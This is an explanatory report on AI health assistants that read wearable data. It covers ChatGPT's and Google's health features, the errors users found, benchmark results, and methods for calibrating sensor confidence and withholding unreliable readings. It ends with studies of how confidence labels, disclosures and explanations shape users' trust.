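OpenAI first offered its health feature to a small group of users in January 2026. In July, it opened a revised version to adults in the United States, including those on the free plan (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data, which also receives data from devices such as Garmin watches and Oura rings.

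The January version had a separate space for health conversations, but testers held more than 70% of theirs elsewhere in ChatGPT. The company therefore let the chatbot use connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission. Readings can now affect dinner suggestions as well as answers about the heart. According to the help page, ChatGPT may also send an unprompted update when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data. If a new watch can produce an apparent trend, it could presumably trigger such an update.

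Google announced its Health Coach in May 2026. The coach runs on the company's Gemini models and offers fitness plans, summaries of medical records and a chatbot (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). It is part of the Google Health app, which replaced the Fitbit app. According to the company's *Google Health* listing on Medicare.gov, the app accepts data from other makers' wearables. The coach is a paid feature that users can turn off (Persaud, 2026, *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*). Google also sells Health Guardian, a set of features that includes a monthly report that may warn of high blood pressure.

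Apple had not yet released its AI overhaul of the Health app when Snyder (2026) tested it in September for *I tried the new Apple Health app*. Developers could use a test version, and Apple planned to release the app later in the year.

### Errors that users have found

The columnist's trial in January is the most detailed account of such an assistant going wrong. He gave ChatGPT a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to score his heart health and longevity. It gave him an F, which rose to a D after he added his medical records. His own doctor said he was at low risk of a heart attack. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's assessment "baseless" and objected to the weight it placed on heart rate variability.

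When the columnist repeated the question, ChatGPT's grades ranged from F to B. It also forgot his age and sex between conversations and sometimes ignored his recent blood tests. Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave him grades between C and B−. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the large swings and was working on more stable answers. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots.

One man's experience with an early version can't show how often ChatGPT made such mistakes, let alone how often it makes them now. But it gave the same heart both an F and a B, so at least some of the grades were wrong. Someone who asked only once would have had no sign of this, and might have reacted as he did to the F, by panicking and going for a run.

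Google's coach has also made errors. TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* reports that Fitbit users complained about made-up statements, and Boxall's article includes a screenshot in which the coach failed to update an entry after the user corrected the workout type. Such complaints can't show how common the errors are. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, found the app much improved by August, though he thought its AI remembered too much.

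### How well language models interpret wearable data

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 real people. For each question, the model received up to 500 days of the person's daily readings, plus facts such as their age and, where relevant, blood tests. About two-thirds of the questions required calculations, such as finding which two readings rose and fell together most closely. The others asked what the data implied for the person's health. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right.

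| Model | All questions | Calculation | Health interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4, able to run programs | 71.3% | 72.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.6% | 13.6% | 31.7% |

All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on interpretation than on calculation. That makes their errors hard for a wearer to notice, because the medical explanation may be sensible while the figure behind it is wrong. Letting GPT-5.4 write and run short programs removed most of this weakness, raising its calculation score by 28 percentage points and its interpretation score by only about 5.

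Some models seemed to answer from general knowledge instead of the person's data. Lee and colleagues asked models about pairs of readings that are related almost by definition, such as steps and active calories, and about pairs that happened to be just as closely related in that person, such as resting heart rate and stress level. GPT-5.4 got 63% of the first kind of question right and 15% of the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98% and 94%, so language models can avoid this flaw. But a wearer using a model that has it could get an answer that doesn't fit their own data, even if it is true of most people.

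The models in this test are no longer the newest. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by July, two months before the results came out. A finished product may also do better than the model alone, because it can include software that does the calculations.

The test has a more basic limit, which newer models won't remove. Lee and colleagues calculated the correct answers from the readings, so a model could get every question about stress right even if the stress readings had little to do with how the person felt. The researchers also discarded ambiguous cases to give each question one clear answer, but wearers ask about ambiguous cases too.

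*AskWearables* (2026) tested software that addresses the calculation problem by working out the relevant figures first and passing only those to the model. On questions about synthetic data, nine models averaged 97% with it, compared with 82% and 83% in two other set-ups. Models that did poorly with raw data improved most. But on a different set of questions, two of three leading models did worse with the software. Like the programs that helped GPT-5.4, this method makes the arithmetic more reliable but can't correct a bad reading.

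Existing tests hardly ever check whether a model notices bad readings. In *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) reviewed eight sets of test questions, not including WearableQA, and classified nearly 28,000 questions from six of them. Only about 0.2% concerned data quality, such as missing values or a disconnected sensor. About 87% asked for a simple fact or summary, such as yesterday's step count.

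The test had few questions about data quality, and they usually weren't linked to later tasks. A model might have to find the incorrect glucose values in a week of data, but the test didn't check whether it then left those values out of its analysis. Wearers need that second ability most. A model that can list the gaps in a heart rate record when asked, but then calculates a trend as if the record were complete, would still give bad advice.

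Safety is separate from accuracy. *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which a Google health agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. The percentage doesn't show how serious the gaps were. It also isn't an error rate for the coach that Google's customers use, which may work differently.

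### What the makers have tested

OpenAI evaluates its models with HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations scored against criteria written by physicians. More than 260 physicians have helped with OpenAI's health work. The company's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says this approach helps ensure that the model performs well at tasks such as interpreting data from wearables.

HealthBench only weakly supports that claim. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found that few of its 5,000 examples involve data people have collected about themselves. A model can explain symptoms clearly, recognise an emergency and send people to a doctor at the right moment without being able to tell a real rise in heart rate from an apparent rise caused by switching watches.

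OpenAI also published no separate result for wearable data from the physician comparison that favoured GPT-5.5 Instant. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the model missed fewer warning signs than physicians did. The company also reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It didn't give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Neither the starting nor the final rate would include errors that its monitoring software missed.

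These results also describe an older model. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The company says every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a harder version of HealthBench. That is a good reason to expect better health answers in general, but a weaker one to expect better judgement about sensor errors.

In an evaluation closer to what wearers need, physicians tested OpenAI's health feature with connected health data before its release in July. OpenAI says this helped it measure and improve performance and safety, but it published no figures from the test. Useful figures would show how often the answers were right when the readings were right, and how often the model detected wrong readings. A study would still have to record users' decisions separately, because those figures would describe only the assistant.

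Many of the safeguards OpenAI describes protect privacy. It encrypts connected data, doesn't use it to train its models, and deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source. Other safeguards aim to prevent harm from mistakes. The company says the feature isn't for diagnosis or treatment, tells users to verify important information, and lets them correct outdated records.

A general warning may stop someone from changing their medication because of a chatbot's answer. But it applies equally to an answer based on resting heart rate and one based on a rough estimate of VO2 max, so it can't help the wearer decide which to trust more. It could make trust less accurate if people respond by doubting good answers as much as bad ones. The columnist received disclaimers with his grades, but he couldn't tell from them that the F depended heavily on an estimate that tends to run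 low.

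## Estimating the reliability of each reading and withholding weak ones

To show a wearer which readings to doubt, a device has to estimate how likely each one is to be wrong, without an ECG or questionnaire to compare it with. Its software can check the signal, correct the model's confidence score, add a margin of error, and withhold the reading if the evidence is still too weak.

### Checking the signal

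The earliest signs that a reading may be unreliable appear in the sensor data. An abrupt change in the reflected light suggests that the watch has shifted on the skin, the accelerometer registers movement, and the software can count missing samples. The software can then check whether the beats it has found resemble one another.

Even people who keep still can give a poor signal. *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* (Charlton, Marozas and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from 1,142 people. The ratio of pulse to noise was 18.6 decibels when people lay down, 13.7 when they sat with a hand in their lap, and 9.0 when they stood with the arm hanging. Decibels are logarithmic, so the ratio was about nine times as high lying down as standing. *Signal Quality of Reflective-Mode Photoplethysmograms Across Anatomical Sites* (Ricci, Vivarelli and colleagues, 2026)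 found that the wrist gave the poorest signal of the sites tested, while the lips, nose and temple did about as well as the finger.

One published quality index, by Orphanidou and colleagues, judges a short stretch of signal at a time. *PulseDB*, a paper on a blood pressure dataset, applies it to ten-second segments. The software finds the pulse peaks and checks three rules:

1. The heart rate is between 40 and 180 beats a minute.
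2. No gap between peaks exceeds 3 seconds.
3. The longest gap is less than 2.2 times the shortest.

If a segment passes, the software cuts out a window around each peak, as wide as the median gap between peaks, and averages the windows into a template. It then correlates each beat with the template and averages the correlations to get the index. An index of 1 means that all the beats have the same shape. The reasoning, according to *Influence of Photoplethysmogram Signal Quality on Pulse Arrival Time during Polysomnography*, is that interference makes the signal's shape irregular.

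The rules allow small mistakes. At a steady 60 beats a minute, one missed beat creates a two-second gap among one-second gaps, so the ratio is 2 and the segment passes. Two missed beats in a row raise the ratio to 3, and the segment fails.

These rules can accept bad signals and reject good ones. A runner's steps can produce evenly spaced waves of similar shape, which might pass every rule. Atrial fibrillation makes the gaps between beats uneven, so the third rule may reject a clean recording from someone who has it. The first rule rejects a recording from an athlete whose heart beats 38 times a minute during sleep.

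A third-party app may receive only the finished heart rate, without the light signal. In *Towards a Real-Time Warning System for Detecting Inaccuracies*, Islambouli, Sareban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the error from the last ten seconds of heart rates alone. Their 32 volunteers wore an ECG recorder alongside Garmin and Polar devices for 24 hours, and the researchers held out seven volunteers' data for testing. Warnings of errors above 20 beats a minute were right 84% of the time for Garmin and 86% for Polar, but warnings of errors above 10 beats were right only 58 to 60% of the time.

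The 84% and 86% are correct warnings divided by all warnings, although the paper presents them as the share of bad readings that the system detected. That share is unknown, because the formula leaves out bad readings that triggered no warning. The results for larger errors also seem to rest on very few warnings. The test set had almost 600,000 windows, but the Polar figures of 75%, 83.33% and 90% would result from just 3 correct warnings out of 4, 5 out of 6 and 9 out of 10.

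A good signal doesn't guarantee a good reading, especially for stress. Farahani, Cao and Rahmani (2026), in *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough*, trained a random forest on WESAD, the laboratory stress dataset, and reached 93% average accuracy on people it hadn't seen. For one of the 15 people, the model missed every stressed window. That person's recording had no missing samples, plausible gaps between heartbeats and movement within the usual range, although the researchers couldn't rule out some remaining interference.

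### Correcting the model's confidence

Most classifiers output a percentage with each label. The percentage is well calibrated if labels given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers sort its labels into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, a guide to uncertainty in pulse signals, define the expected calibration error (ECE) as:

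ECE = sum over all bins of (labels in bin ÷ all labels) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take an invented watch that has labelled 1,000 moments as low, medium or high stress:

| Stated confidence | Labels | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 600 | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| 70 to 90% | 200 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Under 70% | 200 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

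The ECE is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.106. On average, the stated confidence is off by about 11 percentage points, and here it is always too high.

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence without retraining the model. Before a neural network states a percentage, it computes a raw score v for each label. The usual conversion, with an added number T called the temperature, is:

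confidence in a label = e^(v ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(v ÷ T) over all labels)

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for high stress, 1 for medium and 0 for low. With T = 1, the ordinary setting, the confidence in "high" is 94%. With T = 2, it falls to 74%. "High" still has the largest score, so the label stays the same. Developers choose the T that gives the right answers the highest probability overall on labelled readings kept out of training.

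A single temperature may not suit every level of confidence. Histogram binning replaces each confidence figure with the accuracy observed in its bin, so the invented watch would show 90% instead of 96%, 60% instead of 80%, and 45% instead of 60%. Each bin needs enough labelled readings to estimate its accuracy well.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate its correct labels from its mistakes. If the invented watch gave all 1,000 labels a confidence of 75%, its ECE would be zero because 750 of them are right, but the wearer couldn't tell from the scores which 250 to ignore.

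*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested eight techniques on pulse signals. One task was to detect atrial fibrillation in 25-second wrist recordings. Without these techniques, one network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.122. The best combination reduced this to 0.048 by averaging many runs of the network with random parts switched off, then applying isotonic regression, a more flexible relative of histogram binning.

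This improvement masked a serious drop, from 67% to 36%, in the share of atrial fibrillation recordings that the network labelled correctly. The share for other recordings rose from 77% to 95%. Harris and colleagues note that such corrections favour the more common class. The ECE also got worse within each class, rising to 0.229 for recordings without atrial fibrillation and 0.338 for recordings with it.

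The errors within each class don't necessarily mean that the detector is poorly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated detector could give 100 recordings an 80% chance of atrial fibrillation and label them all as atrial fibrillation. It would be right about the 80 that have the condition and wrong about the other 20, so its accuracy would be 100% in one class and 0% in the other, and neither would match the stated 80%. Wearers don't know their true rhythm beforehand, so it is more useful to check calibration in groups that a device can identify in advance, such as people over 65. The drop in detected cases is still a real drawback. The test recordings came from only 24 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

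### A margin of error for heart rate

An interval is more useful than a confidence percentage for a number such as heart rate. A resting reading of 104 beats per minute is clearly above the 100-beat cutoff for a fast heart rate if the margin of error is 3 beats, but not if it is 9.

Some models estimate the margin of error in their own readings, which works only if they can detect when the pulse is missing. In one example, *KID-PPG* (2024) removed the pulse from a light signal and tested three networks on it. Two still gave heart rates close to the truth, presumably through shortcuts learned in training. The third, which had been guided to rely on the pulse, reported a large uncertainty.

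Split conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any model, using its past errors. Suppose 19 volunteers, chosen at random from the expected users, each give one resting reading while wearing an ECG, and the maker wants intervals that contain the true heart rate 90% of the time. Following the guide by Harris and colleagues, the maker would:

1. Keep these 19 readings separate from the data used to train the model.
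2. Calculate the size of each error, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. Say the four largest are 6, 7, 9 and 14 beats a minute.
4. Multiply one more than the number of readings by 0.9 and round up. Here 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the maker takes the 18th smallest error, which is 9.
5. Add and subtract this error from each new reading.

A new reading of 72 then gets an interval from 63 to 81. The method requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, and a poor model gets wide intervals.

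In this basic version, every reading gets the same margin, even though an error of 9 beats is much more likely in a sprint than in bed. If the model also estimates its typical error for each reading, the maker can divide each actual error by its estimate and sort the results instead. If the value chosen from that list is 2, a resting reading with an estimated error of 1.5 beats gets a margin of 3 beats, and a sprint reading with an estimated error of 8 gets a margin of 16.

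The 90% guarantee holds only if new readings resemble the calibration readings. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new readings carries no information. This condition fails if all 19 volunteers were resting and the new wearer is exercising. It also fails if all 19 readings came from one person and the device is then used on someone else, because the first person's errors may be unusually small.

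Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all readings. If 80% of readings are taken at rest and 20% during exercise, intervals that are right for 99% of the resting readings but only 54% of the exercise readings are still right for 90% overall (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54).

In tests outside wearables, the method can fail badly with new people. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied it to five models that predict kidney disease, with the target that 90% of predictions include the right answer. Four of the five met this target on patients from the original dataset, but on a different group, only 21 to 25% of predictions included the right answer. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) found that standard versions also fell short on new patients' brain-wave recordings, while a version that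 took account of similarity between recordings did better.

Other versions of conformal prediction adjust as conditions change. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the standard method failed after an abrupt change, while several methods that gave more weight to recent data recovered. These methods depend on measuring recent errors. A weather forecaster can do that the next day, but a watch has no ECG running alongside it to reveal its errors, so it can't easily use these methods.

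### Deciding what to show

Once a device has a confidence for each reading, it can withhold the weakest ones. Two figures describe the result, following the definitions in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025):

coverage = readings shown ÷ all readings

error among shown readings = wrong readings shown ÷ readings shown

The invented watch got 250 of its 1,000 stress labels wrong, an error of 25%. If it shows only the 600 labels with the highest confidence, 60 of those are wrong, so coverage falls to 60% and the error to 10%. Hiding 400 labels at random would have left the error at about 25%, so the improvement comes entirely from ranking the labels by confidence. However, the watch also hides 210 labels that were right.

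The right cutoff depends on how much harm a wrong reading does. If showing a wrong reading is four times as bad as showing a right one is good, it's worth showing readings that are more than 80% likely to be right (4 ÷ 5). If it is nine times as bad, the cutoff should be 90%. This calculation needs calibrated confidence. On the invented watch, labels given about 80% confidence were right only 60% of the time, so an 80% cutoff would show many labels that should have been withheld.

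A maker can also set the cutoff directly from labelled data. *Uncertainty-Aware PPG-2-ECG for Enhanced Cardiovascular Diagnosis using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method that shows as many results as possible while keeping the error among them below a chosen limit. Like conformal intervals, the method works only if future signals resemble the labelled ones.

Conformal prediction can also be used to decide when to withhold a label. For each recording, it lists every label whose confidence passes a threshold set from the calibration data. Suppose a detector puts the chance of atrial fibrillation at 55%, which leaves 45% for no atrial fibrillation. Neither label passes a threshold of 60%, and both pass a threshold of 40%. In either case the method doesn't single out one label, so the device can withhold the reading.

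In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) tested withholding unclear results from two atrial fibrillation detectors, using 260,000 simulated 25-second pulse signals. One detector was a neural network that used the light signal, and the other used measures of irregular rhythm and a signal-quality index. Withholding unclear results removed 6 to 12% of the network's false positives and 36 to 64% of the other detector's.

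The table shows how much atrial fibrillation each detector found before any withholding, and how many results it would then withhold.

| Disturbance | Network: cases found | Network: results withheld | Rhythm detector: cases found | Rhythm detector: results withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 3% | 94% | 7% |
| Poor contact for 12 seconds | 85% | 4% | 81% | 26% |
| Hand movement for 12 seconds | 76% | 4% | 80% | 28% |
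| Forearm movement for 12 seconds | 67% | 4% | 75% | 30% |
| Sensor displaced for 12 seconds | 40% | 6% | 63% | 34% |

When the sensor moved, the network missed 60% of cases but marked only 6% of its results as unclear. Its confidence was high even when it was wrong, so no confidence cutoff would have helped much. The other detector withheld far more results as the signal worsened, possibly because it took signal quality into account. Sološenko and colleagues set the thresholds with undisturbed signals, so the 90% guarantee didn't apply to the disturbed ones. Simulation let them control each disturbance exactly, but recordings from real wrists may contain kinds of disturbance they didn't include.

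Withholding weak readings can prevent a false alert, but it can't reveal an abnormal rhythm that movement has hidden. A wearer who gets no alert also can't tell whether the watch found a normal rhythm or had no usable signal. Unusable signals are common even during rest. Sološenko and colleagues cite a study in which nearly a third of night-time pulse recordings were impossible to interpret.

Results for stress are less encouraging. Farahani and colleagues built a monitor to catch failures like those for the person whose stress the model always missed. The monitor learns how someone's pulse, sweat and skin temperature normally vary together, and withholds a label when that relationship looks unusual. It withheld 3 of that person's 21 stressed windows, and the model labelled the other 18 "not stressed". Across all 15 people, false stress alerts fell only from 29 to 27.

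On a second dataset of 35 people, the monitor reduced false alerts from 94 to 92. Withholding the same number of labels with a plain confidence cutoff reduced them to 71. The model found only 13% of the stressed windows in that dataset, a larger problem that neither method addressed. The model's average accuracy was still 74% because most windows weren't stressed.

### Checking each group and situation

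An overall error rate can hide a group for whom the device works badly. Suppose a watch takes 1,000 readings from each of two groups and uses the same reliability cutoff for both. It shows 900 readings to the first group, with 40 wrong, and 500 to the second, with 100 wrong. The error rate among all 1,400 shown readings is 10%, but it is about 4% in the first group and 20% in the second.

The maker could raise the cutoff for the second group until the error rates match, but that group would then see even fewer than 500 readings. The product can therefore be much less useful to one group even when the readings shown are equally accurate for both, so makers need to check both coverage and error for each group.

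Activity is the most obvious thing to check, since movement and posture change the signal within minutes. Withholding readings also distorts daily averages. If a watch drops most readings from an afternoon on foot, its average for the day mainly reflects the hours spent sitting. Noise can also make the stated margins of error wrong. In *RF-BayesPhysNet* (2025), which measured pulse with a camera, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true heart rate dropped quickly once noise reached a medium level.

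Darker skin can weaken the signal, and Mulholland and colleagues found more gaps in the records of people with darker skin. A better sensor setting may help more than a stricter cutoff for withholding readings. Charlton and colleagues found that signal quality stayed level or fell with darker skin when they compared people at the same level of returned light, but stayed level or rose when that level could vary. They conclude that devices should adjust the brightness of their light.

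But only six of their participants were known to have the darkest skin type. A device could work for all six and still fail for more than a third of people with that skin type. If it failed for 39% of them, it would still work for all six participants about 5% of the time by chance.

Age also matters. Two of the three quality measures used by Charlton and colleagues improved with age, so a cutoff based on those measures might withhold more readings from younger wearers. Sološenko and colleagues trained their detectors on heart patients who were about 70 on average, and warn that younger or healthier people may produce different signals. A confidence figure that is accurate for a 70-year-old after a heart attack may therefore be wrong for a young, healthy wearer.

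A signal-quality check that rejects uneven gaps between heartbeats will remove more readings from people with irregular rhythms, who may need them most. Makers can avoid some of this by judging the shape of each beat separately from its timing.

The mix of wearers matters even if the device treats each group consistently. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) points out that intervals will miss the true value too often if difficult cases are more common among users than in the calibration data. A maker that calibrates on young, lean office workers and sells mainly to older people with heart disease should expect such misses.

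Reliability estimates may need to be checked for each wearer, at least for stress. *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection* (Oliver and Dakshit, 2025) reports 55 to 83% accuracy on people who were new to the model, and over 99% when the training data included the same people. If a model were calibrated on people in its training data, its confidence scores would therefore be far too high for a new customer.

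### When the label itself is poor

All these methods compare a model's output with a reference, so they can't correct a reference that measures the wrong thing. If a model trained on WESAD is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the recordings it rates as 90% likely to be "stress" came from the speech and arithmetic test. That 90% is not the chance that a wearer feels stressed at their desk.

Lepley and colleagues separate several questions that a single confidence figure can combine. Even when a sensor captures the pulse well and an algorithm converts it accurately into the intended output, that output may not represent what its name suggests.

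A maker could calibrate its stress labels against wearers' own reports from daily life. If the signals carried as little information about felt stress as Garmin's score did in the Leiden study, the calibrated probability of stress would hardly change from one moment to the next. For someone who feels stressed 10% of the time, it would stay near 10%, and a watch with any sensible cutoff would almost never show "stressed".

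## How displays and explanations change trust

Once a device can estimate how reliable a reading is, its maker has to decide what to show the wearer. The display can include a confidence level, a description of the device's limits, an explanation of how it produced the reading, more careful wording, or a question for the wearer to answer first. In tests, some of these sensible-sounding options have led people to trust the wrong things.

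Most of the evidence comes from tasks that don't involve wearables. The main experiments below tested confidence labels on logic puzzles, disclosures of a system's limits in judging photographs of skin, and explanations in software that rates writing. Another experiment used pictures of a smartwatch, and one had people wear a shirt with a working sensor in daily life.

### Stated confidence

A confidence label appears beside the reading, as in "Stress: high (low confidence)". The wearer should rely on the reading when confidence is high and on their own judgement when it is low. The label helps only if the stated confidence tends to be higher for right readings than for wrong ones.

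In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to AI advice when the AI's confidence can be misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right for ten puzzles. The AI's confidence was high for right advice or low for wrong advice on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and moderate on the other five.

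The share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles and by 2 points on the seven. The paper's summary lists these gains as "+20%" and "+2%", which a reader could mistake for relative increases. In a pilot study, people solved about 26% of the puzzles unaided. A gain of 20 percentage points would bring that to about 46%, while a relative increase of 20% would bring it to only about 31%.

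Low confidence was especially harmful when the advice was right. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index of how often people kept a wrong answer after seeing right advice, where a value above 1 means that more people kept it than changed it. The index was 0.54 when the confidence matched the advice well and 6.29 when it didn't. A similar index for abandoning a right answer after wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46, so most people who started out right kept their answer even when the wrong advice was confident.

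The experiment shows that people follow stated confidence, and misleading confidence can cancel most of the benefit of advice. It can't show whether a confidence label is better than none, because every participant saw the advice with a label. The two sets of puzzles also differed, and everyone solved them in the same order, so some of the gap could come from the puzzles.

Confidence labels on real devices would also be less helpful than the good labels in this experiment, which never showed high confidence for wrong advice. Even a perfectly calibrated watch is wrong one time in five when it shows 80% confidence, so its wearer will sometimes see a wrong reading labelled with high confidence.

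Participants rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Their ratings depended much less on whether the confidence was well matched to the advice (2.21 against 2.09). A company that designed its watch around such ratings would have more reason to make the watch sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

The choice between words and percentages for expressing confidence is also unsettled. Fregosi and colleagues used words because people read the same percentage differently, and even researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another. But "medium confidence" has no fixed meaning either, and a wearer can't check it against a track record. Someone could test a statement such as "readings like this one are right about 7 times in 10."

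### Disclosed limits

A maker can also describe a reading's weaknesses during setup, before the wearer has formed an opinion of it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK, using an AI system that looks for skin cancer. Each person judged predictions for 15 photographs, each shown beside a melanoma score, a separate reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction.

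The five groups differed in what they learned beforehand. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw confident examples, the third saw unconfident examples, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction greatly, even though the skin in it was the same.

The people who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than the people who saw no examples (73 against 67 on a 100-point scale). They also estimated the system's accuracy about 6 points higher. The warning itself may have had very little effect, because the people who received it had also seen examples, and their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning. If the warning did increase trust, it may be because a maker who admits a fault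 seems more competent or honest.

Participants' trust didn't get closer to the system's accuracy over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because they never found out which predictions were right. People who wear a stress tracker usually don't find out whether its readings are right either.

The photographs people saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. Which of the five sets they saw explained on average about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the system's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality, but much of it could be arithmetic. Someone who rates every prediction at 70, without noticing any difference in quality, will look perfectly calibrated if the system is right 70% of the time in their set, and 20 points too trusting if it is right 50% of the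 time. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Disclosure has worked better in other settings. Wischnewski and colleagues' review of 96 papers describes an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues in which people using a less capable automated vehicle had fewer accidents if they had learned what it could and couldn't do. The review also cites evidence that updating people about a system's reliability as it changes works better than giving them one fixed figure.

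This is a good argument for explaining a limitation next to the reading it affects. A runner who read in January that a watch can count steps as heartbeats may have forgotten by June. The runner could use a short note during the run, when the step rate and the displayed heart rate are nearly equal.

### Explanations that reassure the wrong people

An explanation describes how a system reached its result. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied explanations with a working version of the E-meter, the mood gauge whose needle moved at random in the earlier pilot. The new version had learned from 6,249 short diary entries which words go with good and bad moods. Its estimates were still rough, with an average error of about 16 points out of 100. The plain display showed users only the gauge, while the detailed display also changed the colour of each word to show how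 the software had scored it.

Before trying the two versions, 74 people expected the detailed one to be slightly more accurate (4.57 against 4.24 on the rating scale). After using both, half preferred each version, and they trusted the two about equally. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although scores on a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

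About a quarter of those who chose the plain version said they liked it because it considered their writing as a whole. Both versions actually added up the same word scores, but nothing in the plain display showed these users that they were mistaken.

*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, by the same two researchers, looked more closely at who gains and who loses trust. The 41 participants each used one version, then rated the mood of their own writing, the mood the meter had shown and the meter's accuracy. The table applies the study's published formula to different gaps, in points on a seven-point scale, between the person's own rating and the meter's.

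| Gap between the user and the meter | Predicted accuracy rating, plain version | Predicted accuracy rating, detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

With the plain version, people judged the meter almost entirely by whether it agreed with them. With the colours, that link was weaker and no longer statistically significant. People who disagreed with the meter were reassured that it was at least doing something sensible, while people who agreed with it noticed individual words that it had scored wrongly. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the software had scored "thrilled" as very positive.

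If the writer's own view is the right standard, the explanation raised trust in wrong results and lowered trust in correct ones. But the people who lost confidence had also learned that the software ignores context and will make the same mistake again. An explanation can therefore improve someone's understanding of a system while making them worse at judging individual results. The study had only 41 participants, so the exact figures in the table are uncertain, and nobody had to act on a rating.

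Explanations can also make people doubt things the software got right. In interviews with 12 students, several objected that the meter scored the word "I" as slightly negative, even though research links frequent use of "I" with low mood. A wearer might react the same way on learning that a seemingly calm hour was counted as strained because of a heavy lunch.

Springer and Whittaker propose explaining a rating in stages. The user would first see only the overall rating and a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One press would show a sentence of explanation, the next would show the few words that mattered most, and further presses would show the remaining words, the data and the model. The idea came partly from a student who tried to press the button a second time and was disappointed that nothing more appeared.

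This would spare most people detail they don't want, but Springer and Whittaker didn't test the full sequence. Their results also suggest that users who never press the button may keep an inflated idea of what the software can do. The first screen should therefore show the most important limit, which for a stress score is probably that the sensor picks up bodily activation, whatever the cause.

A clear explanation such as "Your heart rate variability was low" describes the process behind a stress reading, but the wearer still has to guess how often a low value goes with feeling stressed. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people differ in how well they can infer this from the explanation.

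### Words, ranges and trends

Rewording a notification can make it more accurate without changing the sensor. Suppose a watch sends 100 notifications to people who are sitting still. Their heart rate is higher than usual in 95 cases, and they feel stressed in 30. The notification "You are stressed" would be right 30% of the time, while "Your heart rate is higher than usual while you are still" would be right 95% of the time.

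The wearer can also check the second message by taking their pulse, and the message leaves the cause open. That probably matters most to people who are unsure what they feel, since labels like those in the experiment by Hollis and colleagues may sway them more. However, someone who worries about their heart may find the plainer message more alarming than a remark about stress.

In *Emotional Biosensing*, Howell, Chuang and colleagues (2018) criticise products that sort feelings into a few fixed categories or place mood on a single scale from 0 to 100. They argue that both approaches oversimplify experience and ignore its context, and they ask designers to be more humble in their claims about what people feel. They also question automatic advice. A suggested breathing exercise might suit a hectic morning but could be grating during a family emergency.

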